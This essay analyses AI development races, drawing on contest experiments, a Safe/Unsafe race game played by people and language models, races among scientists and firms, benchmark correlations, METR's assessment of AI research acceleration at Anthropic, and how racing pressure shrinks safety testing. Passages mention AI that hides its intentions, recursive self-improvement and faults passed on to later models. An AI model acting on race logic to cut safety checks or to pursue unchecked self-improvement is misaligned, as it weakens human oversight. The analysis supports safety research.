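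In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020), 144 students at Purdue University competed in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency. Each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100, which cost e²/100 francs. A computer multiplied the effort by a random number to get the student's performance.

Every student played 20 rounds under each of three rules, and the computer reshuffled the pairs after every round. Under the "best performer wins" rule, the student who performed better got the whole prize. In the lottery, a student with 60 per cent of the pair's total performance had a 60 per cent chance of getting the whole prize. Under proportional sharing, the same student received 60 per cent of the prize, or 60 francs.

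These rules separate decisiveness, meaning how much a lead counts, from prize concentration. Switching from the lottery to "best performer wins" makes the contest more decisive, but one student still gets the whole prize. Switching from proportional sharing to the lottery concentrates the prize without making the contest more decisive.

The random number ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in half the sessions and from 0 to 2 in the other half, which made luck more important there. The table shows average effort and spending per student in each round.

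| Rule | Luck | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted spending (francs) | Actual spending (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | Less | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Lottery | Less | 34.6 | 51.3 | 12.0 | 30.3 |
| Proportional sharing | Less | 34.6 | 45.2 | 12.0 | 22.9 |
| Best performer wins | More | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Lottery | More | 31.1 | 46.1 | 9.7 | 24.2 |
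| Proportional sharing | More | 31.1 | 42.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |

Students put in the most effort in the most decisive contest, as theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than expected. When luck mattered less, students were predicted to spend four times as much under "best performer wins" as in the lottery. They spent 43 per cent more, mainly because they spent two and a half times the predicted amount in the lottery.

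Concentrating the prize also raised spending, although in theory it shouldn't affect anyone who cares only about average earnings. Students spent about a third more in the lottery than under proportional sharing when luck mattered less, and 15 per cent more when it mattered more.

Some students seem to have wanted to win for its own sake. In a separate contest with no prize, almost 60 per cent of the students still spent money trying to win. Those who spent the most in that contest also tried harder in the others, while students who disliked risk tended to try less hard.

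So the formulas for equal competitors may underestimate how hard people already race when a contest isn't very decisive, and overestimate how much a decisive capability would add. But this experiment couldn't detect effort lost in the fight for second place, because the students competed in pairs, where the runner-up is also last. The students were also equally able, so the experiment provides little evidence about discouragement. Cason and colleagues cite several other experiments in which weaker competitors tried less hard against stronger ones.

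It is harder to say whether a company would overspend as the students did. The students earned an average of $24.50 for the whole session, whereas an AI developer spends billions and has investors who may object to overspending for the sake of winning. But a founder who controls a company may want to win as much as the students did, and has far more money to spend on it.

### Safe and unsafe moves in an AI race

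The students could only choose how hard to try, but players in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* could also cut corners. The 340 participants, recruited online, played technology companies competing in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it paid 2.4 units to Safe's 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it paid 2 to Safe's 0.6.

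A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

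For a race of nine rounds, the expected earnings per player would be as follows:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does (earnings of the first player) | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always chooses Safe, so both players are tempted to make one. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe lose nearly everything. When it is 10 per cent, they do slightly better than two who always choose Safe.

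After the first round, participants chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. They were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that they would be. People who avoided risk in a separate gambling task did not choose Safe more often in the race.

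The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and more than two-thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In one analysis, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have had about a 70 per cent chance after the rival played Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect of the rival's move was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

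The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

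The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to be reckless. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payments for Unsafe without risk. A trailing AI developer doesn't have this protection, because its systems can cause an accident whether or not it wins. The experiment also left out harm to the rival or anyone else, which is central to the models of a shared catastrophe.

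The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. If the response to rivals is real, one reckless developer could make the others less careful, whether they are racing for a single decisive capability or competing within one profitable niche.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

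| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the human participants, but their choices depended mostly on the rival's last move, which had little influence on the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people behaved much the same at a maximum risk of 60 per cent as at 90 per cent.

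A short description of the company's executive had a much larger effect than any of this. When Pham and colleagues changed the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their behaviour in the race. The models may therefore have been following a hint about how to act instead of responding to competition.

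The models may not have understood the game either. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. Pham and colleagues did not give this test to the models in the table, which may be better at it.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding rivals had no consistent effect in these races, and the payments in each round also changed with the number of players.

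In both studies the winner always got all 100 units, so we can't tell whether people or models would have been safer if the runner-up had received a share. A useful test would keep the total at 100 but give the loser 40. In the nine-round example with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe move against a Safe rival would then raise a player's expected earnings by only about 4 units, instead of 40. In theory, the race should be much safer, but participants who hardly reacted when the risk changed from 60 to 90 per cent might not react to the smaller gain either.

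*Falling Behind* cites some indirect evidence from experiments with other kinds of contests, in which people often took more risks when more of the reward went to the winner. Their risk-taking also depended on details such as their position and earlier results.

### Scientists racing to publish first

Outside laboratory experiments, the clearest evidence that competition reduces care comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These biologists submit their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure. The archive also scores each structure on objective measures, such as how detailed the experimental data are and how well the structure fits them.

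Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project had looked before anyone solved the structure. They used details such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

About 10 per cent of the promising projects were races between two teams, compared with 6 per cent of the unpromising ones. Teams finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their results was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

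Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to worry about being first.

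In these publicly funded groups, quality also fell as projects became more promising, but by less. Using them as a comparison, competition is estimated to have led other scientists to finish promising projects more than four months sooner, with quality 0.4 standard deviations lower. This estimate is better if hidden difficulties affect both kinds of team equally, but it would be too low if the publicly funded groups also raced to some extent.

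Hill and Stein then ran an experiment within a survey of 309 of these biologists. Those who imagined that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same project expected to finish it in 11 months, while those who imagined no rival expected to take 17. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, with an overall score about 3 per cent lower. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. The effect on checks is small, but people may not like to admit they would skip them.

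These effects occurred even though the race wasn't winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in a top journal. So people may rush even when second place brings most of the rewards of first. In the *Race to the Bottom* model, scientists rush more when rewards are more unequal, but the data can't test this because they compare projects that differ in potential, not in how credit is divided.

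Like these scientists, AI developers can't see exactly how far a rival has got. But AI developers also sell products to customers who may sue or leave if a product is faulty, so they have a reason to check their work that a university team studying a protein structure doesn't have. This pressure is weaker when a developer uses a new model only inside the company to speed up its own research.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in biology. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, although they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. A faulty AI model can often be replaced too, but replacing it would help little if it had already caused a catastrophe or passed hidden faults on to the models it helped build.

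### Whether drug companies race each other

Companies may behave differently from scientists competing for credit. Hill and Stein note that economists have written far more theory about innovation races than empirical work. One exception they name is Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* (1994), which examines whether drug companies respond to each other's research spending.

Cockburn and Henderson used internal data from ten large drug companies, broken down by research programme. The breakdown matters because you can't tell from a company's total budget whether it is competing with a rival on a heart drug or working on something else. They found little evidence of racing. Once they allowed for events that affected the whole industry, a company's spending on a programme was only weakly related to what its rivals spent.

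Companies can seem to be racing each other when they are responding to the same news. If biologists discover a new cause of heart disease, several drug companies may increase their research at once, even if none of them cares what the others are doing. Likewise, when AI developers all buy more chips in the same year, they may be reacting to each other or to the same evidence that larger models work better.

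Shared knowledge is one reason why drug companies might not race. When a company publishes a result or files a patent, its rivals learn which approaches work. Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's own research tended to be more successful when its rivals' research was too. In the simplest models of a race, by contrast, a rival's success ends the contest and makes everyone else's research worthless.

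A drug race can also have several winners. A patent usually protects a particular compound, so another company can develop a different compound that treats the same disease. The cholesterol drug Lipitor, for example, was the fifth of its type to reach the American market but became the best-selling of them. A company that expects to profit even if it comes fifth has much less reason to match every increase in a rival's budget.

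This supports the view that niches reduce rivalry, but it comes from the drug industry, where regulators require lengthy trials before a drug goes on sale. A drug company can't get to market first by skipping the trials, whereas an AI developer can often decide for itself how much testing is enough.

The comparison with drug races also depends on what AI developers share. They learn from each other's papers and products, hire each other's staff, and several of them sell similar models at the same time, so today's AI markets look somewhat like the drug industry. Shared knowledge made drug races less winner-take-all. If an AI developer kept an automated researcher's discoveries secret, its rivals would lose much of that knowledge.

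### Disk-drive makers that fell behind

Cockburn and Henderson's results give little evidence about what a company does once it is clearly behind. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied this among makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. These companies competed to store more data on a given area of disk, so it was easy to see who was ahead.

Lerner found that companies trailing the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was, the opposite of what the discouragement effect would suggest. A leader may be reluctant to replace a drive that still sells well, while a company with an inferior drive has less to lose and can learn from the leader's product. Each new generation of drives also brought in sales, so catching up could be worthwhile even without winning a final race.

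Google's attempt to catch up with Anthropic in coding fits this pattern. If other trailing developers respond the same way, a decisive capability might put pressure on more companies than the two leaders.

However, a study of product improvements may miss some of the most discouraged competitors, because companies that leave an industry stop introducing products. We also can't tell from a better drive whether its maker took more risks to catch up. A trailing company might have worked longer hours, copied the leader or cut back on testing, and these would have very different consequences in AI.

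Many of the laser makers, by contrast, left the industry when their niches merged. Disk-drive makers could catch up because a lead in storage density did not make the leader's next improvement much faster. If automated AI research did speed up the leader's later research, a trailing developer could fall further behind even while trying harder than ever.

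## Whether automated AI research is the decisive capability

Automated AI research is the decisive capability only if the developer that leads in it goes on to win most of the other markets. For that to happen, progress in one field must carry over to the others, the lead must bring in the most valuable business, and rivals must be unable to catch up.

### Whether capabilities rise together

A developer that specialises in legal work has no safe niche if the model that is best at coding is usually best at law too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how closely performance in different fields is related by ranking AI models on 15 benchmarks, or standard tests, and calculating the rank correlation for each pair. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

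The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and maths. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

But newer models tend to be better at everything, which raises all these correlations. Suppose two developers each release a model every year for five years, and each new model beats all of the previous year's models on every test. Each year, the first developer's model is slightly better at coding and the second's is slightly better at maths. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between coding and maths is 0.94, despite the developers' different strengths.

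Customers choose among current models, so niches depend on how strongly benchmark scores correlate among models from about the same time. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to show higher correlations. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, which would rank in much the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common.

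Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One of these sums accounts for about half the variation. It gives all the main benchmarks similar, positive weights, so it seems to measure general ability.

A much smaller second factor is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score highly on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, but weak at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The analysis fills in a model's missing scores using the five models most similar to it, which may make models look more alike than they are.

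A strong common factor makes niches harder to defend, because a rival that improves its model in general also improves it in the niche. It also makes coding harder to single out as a decisive capability. Three coding tests have weights of 0.22 to 0.29 on the common factor, compared with 0.30 for a test of advanced science questions, so they seem to measure general ability too. A developer may lead in coding because its models are better at everything. In that case, the race would still have one main prize, but the best general model would win it, and a special effort on coding might not help.

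A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index rates each model on four abilities instead of one and predicts missing test scores much better. The four are abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and performance on older question-answering tests. Coding falls under agentic work rather than being its own ability, and a hard software engineering test and a test of remote work both help to define that category. This suggests that when a developer's models get better at long programming tasks, they may also get better at office work.

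The four abilities are uncertain because scores exist for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of models and tests. Identifying a single set of abilities required extra assumptions, such as that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. The data also include people, who find some puzzles easy that AI models find hard, so some of the four abilities may separate people from AI models more than they separate one developer's models from another's.

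Even a reliable correlation would not explain why capabilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want them all.

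In a contingent world, developers could each specialise in one market and stop trying to outspend each other, but in a deep world specialising would not help, because the same effort counts in every market.

Epoch AI treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths without further investment. Developers also spend large sums on training tasks for particular industries, which suggests that general progress isn't enough, although training on those tasks might improve other abilities too.

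Automated research could be decisive even in a contingent world, where each capability has to be improved separately. A developer with an automated researcher could set it to work on legal reasoning, then chemistry, then spreadsheets. Each improvement would still need its own data and computing power, but the developer would spend less on it than its rivals would.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on a skill so unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained them on it, then checking whether the scores follow general ability. This is hard for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contained. Developers could run a more direct test by training one copy of a model only on coding, leaving another as it was, and measuring how much the first improved at legal or medical work.

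### Where the value lies

A lead in research would be worth a lot in itself if most of AI's value came from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that more of the value will come from AI that does ordinary jobs.

Output per hour of work in the US grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed a similar amount, which makes about a fifth of the growth in total. About half came from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other capital, and much of the rest came from changes such as better management and learning on the job.

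The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. It also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent. Erdil and Barnett think this is probably around five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. An AI system that could do any job would therefore create more value in ordinary work than in research.

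They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. They judge that only 6 of the 14 main tasks they list for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve skills such as handling laboratory equipment or planning long studies.

Critics reply that AI research is easier to automate than medical research. It needs no physical lab work, few regulations require a person to do it, and AI companies already have detailed records of how their staff do it. AI researchers' high salaries make even an expensive automated worker attractive. Mistakes also matter less than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for many failed experiments. And a government might care more about a lead in weapons or chip design than about total economic growth.

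Automated research could still be decisive even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work. The figures on economic growth indicate how much AI could be worth, but not which developer will earn it. Suppose AI earns $95 billion from ordinary work and $5 billion from research tools. If the best automated researcher lets a developer build the best models for ordinary work, that developer can earn most of the $100 billion.

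Whether AI takes over a lot of ordinary work before or after it automates AI research matters more to the race. If ordinary work comes first, several developers will already have large businesses when one of them automates research. Those that lose the research race will still have income, at least until the winner can take their customers. In Gan's model, such income gives laboratories less reason to hurry. If research comes first, the losers will have less income to rely on.

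It is hard to tell from current revenue which uses of AI are worth most, because reliable figures by type of use are scarce. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average. Programmers may well bring in more, but we would also need the number of users in each group to work out coding's share of revenue.

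Usage figures are a poor measure of how much customers value coding, because a coding agent can generate a lot of traffic without being worth more to the customer. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* puts coding at about 44 per cent of traffic from businesses that connect their software to Claude, and at 36 per cent on Anthropic's chat service. Claude is also known for coding, so other developers' customers may use AI models quite differently.

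A few years of revenue data from several developers, broken down by type of use, would be better evidence. If a developer pulled ahead in automated research and then won customers in law or medicine without investing much in either, that would support the idea of a decisive capability. If it gained customers only in coding, that would suggest coding is more of a large niche.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

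A lead in automated research can grow by itself only if AI substantially speeds up the research. The most thorough outside assessment comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

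The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Unreleased models also affect the estimate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make a one-time jump much less plausible.

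METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

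Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, at least part of its lead consists of knowledge that rivals could use.

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

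In an analysis of the eightfold rise, Thomas Kwa considers what happens if work other than coding holds research back. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the number of projects a team finishes. The team's code output can grow far more than that if engineers also use AI to build extra tools and fix old bugs that they would otherwise have ignored, as Anthropic's staff do. This extra code is useful but doesn't necessarily speed up development of the next model.

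Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. People find this hard to judge, and METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, noting that similar surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, asking Claude what it would have done next. By April 2026, its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, according to another copy of Claude that knew how the session ended. For 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. An assistant like this can save researchers from some mistakes,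 but if it worked alone, it would often make worse decisions than they do.

### How far computing power limits the lead

Researchers, whether people or AI systems, need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

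speed of progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, including AI labour, and C is computing power for research, each relative to its starting level. If both double, progress doubles, and computing power accounts for 45 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for such growth, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic.

How long a lead in automated AI research lasts depends partly on computing power, which rivals can buy without discovering anything. A developer with a worse automated researcher but more chips might keep up, at least if chips are available.

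Erdil and Barnett think computing power could be a much tighter limit than this formula implies. The question is how easily researchers can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, while acknowledging that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. With an elasticity of 0.7 and the same starting weights, the formula becomes

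speed of progress = (0.55 × L^(−3/7) + 0.45 × C^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

The table shows the speed of progress if AI adds research labour but computing power stays the same.

| Research labour | Speed with elasticity 1 | Speed with elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 times as much | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 6.4 |

With an elasticity of 0.7, a leader with unlimited automated researchers works at 6.4 times the original speed and can't go faster without more computing power. A rival with as much computing power eventually reaches the same speed after automating its own research, and from then on stays the same number of months behind. With an elasticity of 1, the leader can keep speeding up as its automated researchers improve, so a delay sets its rivals back more.

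Erdil and Barnett also argued that companies had automated a lot of programming without research speeding up dramatically. METR's findings weaken this argument, but they don't rule out a tight limit on computing power. Progress at twice the old speed is possible in both columns, and the columns differ clearly only when AI adds far more research labour.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from early measurements how far self-improvement can go before it levels off. To find them, developers would have to record their research labour, computing power and speed of progress as each new model took over more of the work. If a hundredfold increase in labour made progress 12 times as fast on the same computing power, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. If progress were only 4 or 5 times as fast, a developer could not rely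 on automation alone to stay ahead.

Such measurements would also need to cover work that is hard to mark right or wrong. Epoch AI analyzed whether AI capabilities have accelerated and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. It also found an earlier acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so faster progress can come from a new method as well as from automated researchers.

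### Whether a follower can use the leader's model

If one of two equal developers doubles its speed for a year while the other keeps its pace, the faster one ends up a year ahead, measured at its rival's pace. In Gan's baseline model, a laboratory with a year's lead wins only 55 per cent of the time.

The lead would be shorter if the rival sped up too. METR examined only Anthropic, but other developers also use coding agents in their research. If they all double their speed, a developer six months behind can reach the leader's present position in three months. The leader will have advanced by then, but it will be three months ahead instead of six.

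A follower may also be able to use the leader's work. Suppose a developer uses each model to build the next, then sells access to the latest one. A rival can use that model to help build a more advanced one, without having paid to develop any of the leader's models. The rival could end up ahead if it has more computing power or better staff.

The leader can avoid this by keeping its best model for internal use or selling only a weaker version. It can also limit how much outsiders use the model, since automated research would probably need far more computing power than ordinary customers use. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, of whom 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

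But a developer that keeps its best model private gives up revenue. The same abilities that make a model useful for AI research make it valuable to software companies, and a rival could win those customers by selling a slightly worse model. A developer with other income or patient investors can more easily forgo those sales. Even with secrecy, a leader can lose its advantage if staff leave for a rival or someone steals the model.

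A leader might compromise by releasing each model after using it internally for a few months. If rivals could use the released model as well as the leader does, they would never be much more than a few months behind. But when research is accelerating, a few months can become a very large gap in capability. In Gan's scenario of accelerating research, a rival three months behind is only halfway to superhuman AI when the leader gets there.

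Anthropic's recent sales are weak evidence that a lead in research doesn't immediately become a lead with customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing to offer shares to the public, reports that the company's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz still judges that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI and others, partly because customers disliked some of its models. In the same months, METR was finding that Anthropic's research had sped up.

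However, one quarter is a short time, and we don't know whether Anthropic's research was speeding up more than its rivals' research. Some of the progress was also in models that customers couldn't yet buy. Following several developers for longer would give better evidence. Researchers could measure how far each developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, and how much faster rivals improve after a strong public release. If one developer had a lasting lead, the gap between it and rivals with similar computing power would widen, even after those rivals gained access to its released models.

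### How far companies act as if it were decisive

Some of the companies' statements come close to calling automated research decisive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In a July 2026 statement that Clark reprinted, AI companies' staff also said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

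Other companies have described progress towards the same goal. According to Transformer, OpenAI announced early in 2026 that its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped build itself, and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that one of its models improved the efficiency of its own training. ABC News reported in September that OpenAI had developed a "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude, under human supervision, was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development.

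OpenAI was more cautious about full automation. When it announced its AI research intern, it wrote that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to pursue it should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. A company can think that automated research would decide the race and still hesitate to automate it fully.

Public statements also have other purposes. Anthropic's filing is for potential investors, who will pay more for shares if they expect the company to win an enormous prize. But companies also have to warn investors about what could go wrong, and these warnings tend to include every serious threat. So a warning that Anthropic might lose to rivals is weaker evidence than its business plan.

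Spending is harder to fake, but less is public about it. Google has plenty of other income but still puts scarce researchers on this capability, through its special team for coding. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, but the same data centres can serve customers, train models and run automated research. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny.

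If a developer were certain that automated research would decide everything, it would sell only as much access to its models as it needed to pay for research. Anthropic still serves large numbers of ordinary customers, including Claude Enterprise users who bring in less than $75 a month. These sales could be a way to pay for the race, or a business that Anthropic expects to keep no matter who automates research first. To tell which, we would need to see whether Anthropic takes computing power from customers or from automated research when there isn't enough for both.

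The companies' conduct is therefore consistent with a strong belief in automated research, though they also continue to invest in other markets. Their conduct is weak evidence that the belief is correct. But in contest theory, a firm's spending depends on the prize it expects. If several developers believe that whoever automates research first will win most of the other markets, they can race as if that were true, even if limited computing power or fast followers later prevent it.

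## What each market structure implies for safety work on self-improving AI

If developers expect automated research to decide the race, a delay in that research sets them back more than a delay in any other line of work. Much safety work takes time, so doing it on automated research also sets them back more than doing it elsewhere.

### The price of a month's delay

In the example with Gan's parameters, each laboratory has a secure 30 billion dollars and expects 60 billion in total. Finishing a month later than its rivals costs a laboratory 2.75 per cent of that total, or 1.65 billion. If timing had no effect on the prize, the delay would cost only 0.25 per cent, or 150 million.

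Longer tests cost more. If only one laboratory spent six months checking whether its AI was hiding its intentions, it would lose about 9 billion in a market where timing affects the prize and 0.9 billion in one where it doesn't.

A company with two systems to test could therefore end up with two standards. For a tool that drafts contracts, where a month's delay hardly affects who wins, a month of testing pays if it removes a quarter of a percentage point from the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company. For an automated researcher, it pays only if it removes 2.75 points. So the company would run a test on the contract tool that removed 0.3 points of risk and skip one on the automated researcher that removed 2 points. (This stretches Gan's model, which has only one technology, but the reasoning is the same.)

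The automated researcher is probably the more dangerous of the two, because it can pass its faults on to every later model. If it is much more dangerous, the company may still spend more on its safety in total. But the company would stop testing it when another month of testing could still remove up to 2.75 points of risk, so in that sense the more dangerous system may get less thorough safety work.

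Some safety work need not delay a laboratory. In Gan's baseline, moving one percentage point of computing power from capability research to safety delays a laboratory by about 0.11 months, so it loses about 0.3 per cent of its stake. Taking the same computing power from customers causes no delay, though it would reduce revenue, which the model leaves out. A race is therefore likely to do the most harm to safety work that has to come before the next step, such as testing a finished model before it starts work on its successor.

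### What secure profits change

Niches make caution more attractive by giving a laboratory more to lose. If each secure business were worth 60 billion instead of 30, each laboratory would have 90 billion at stake. A month's delay would still cost about 1.7 billion, but only 1.9 per cent of the larger stake, so a laboratory would accept a month of testing if it cut risk by at least 1.9 percentage points.

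The same profits can also pay for more research. Under Gan's formula for progress, three laboratories that doubled their computing power and kept dividing it the same way would finish in 14.4 months instead of 18. That is slightly faster than in his race with twice the decisiveness, where the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 per cent. However, Gan assumes that extra chips speed up safety research only if a laboratory gives it a larger share of them, so the real increase in risk could be smaller.

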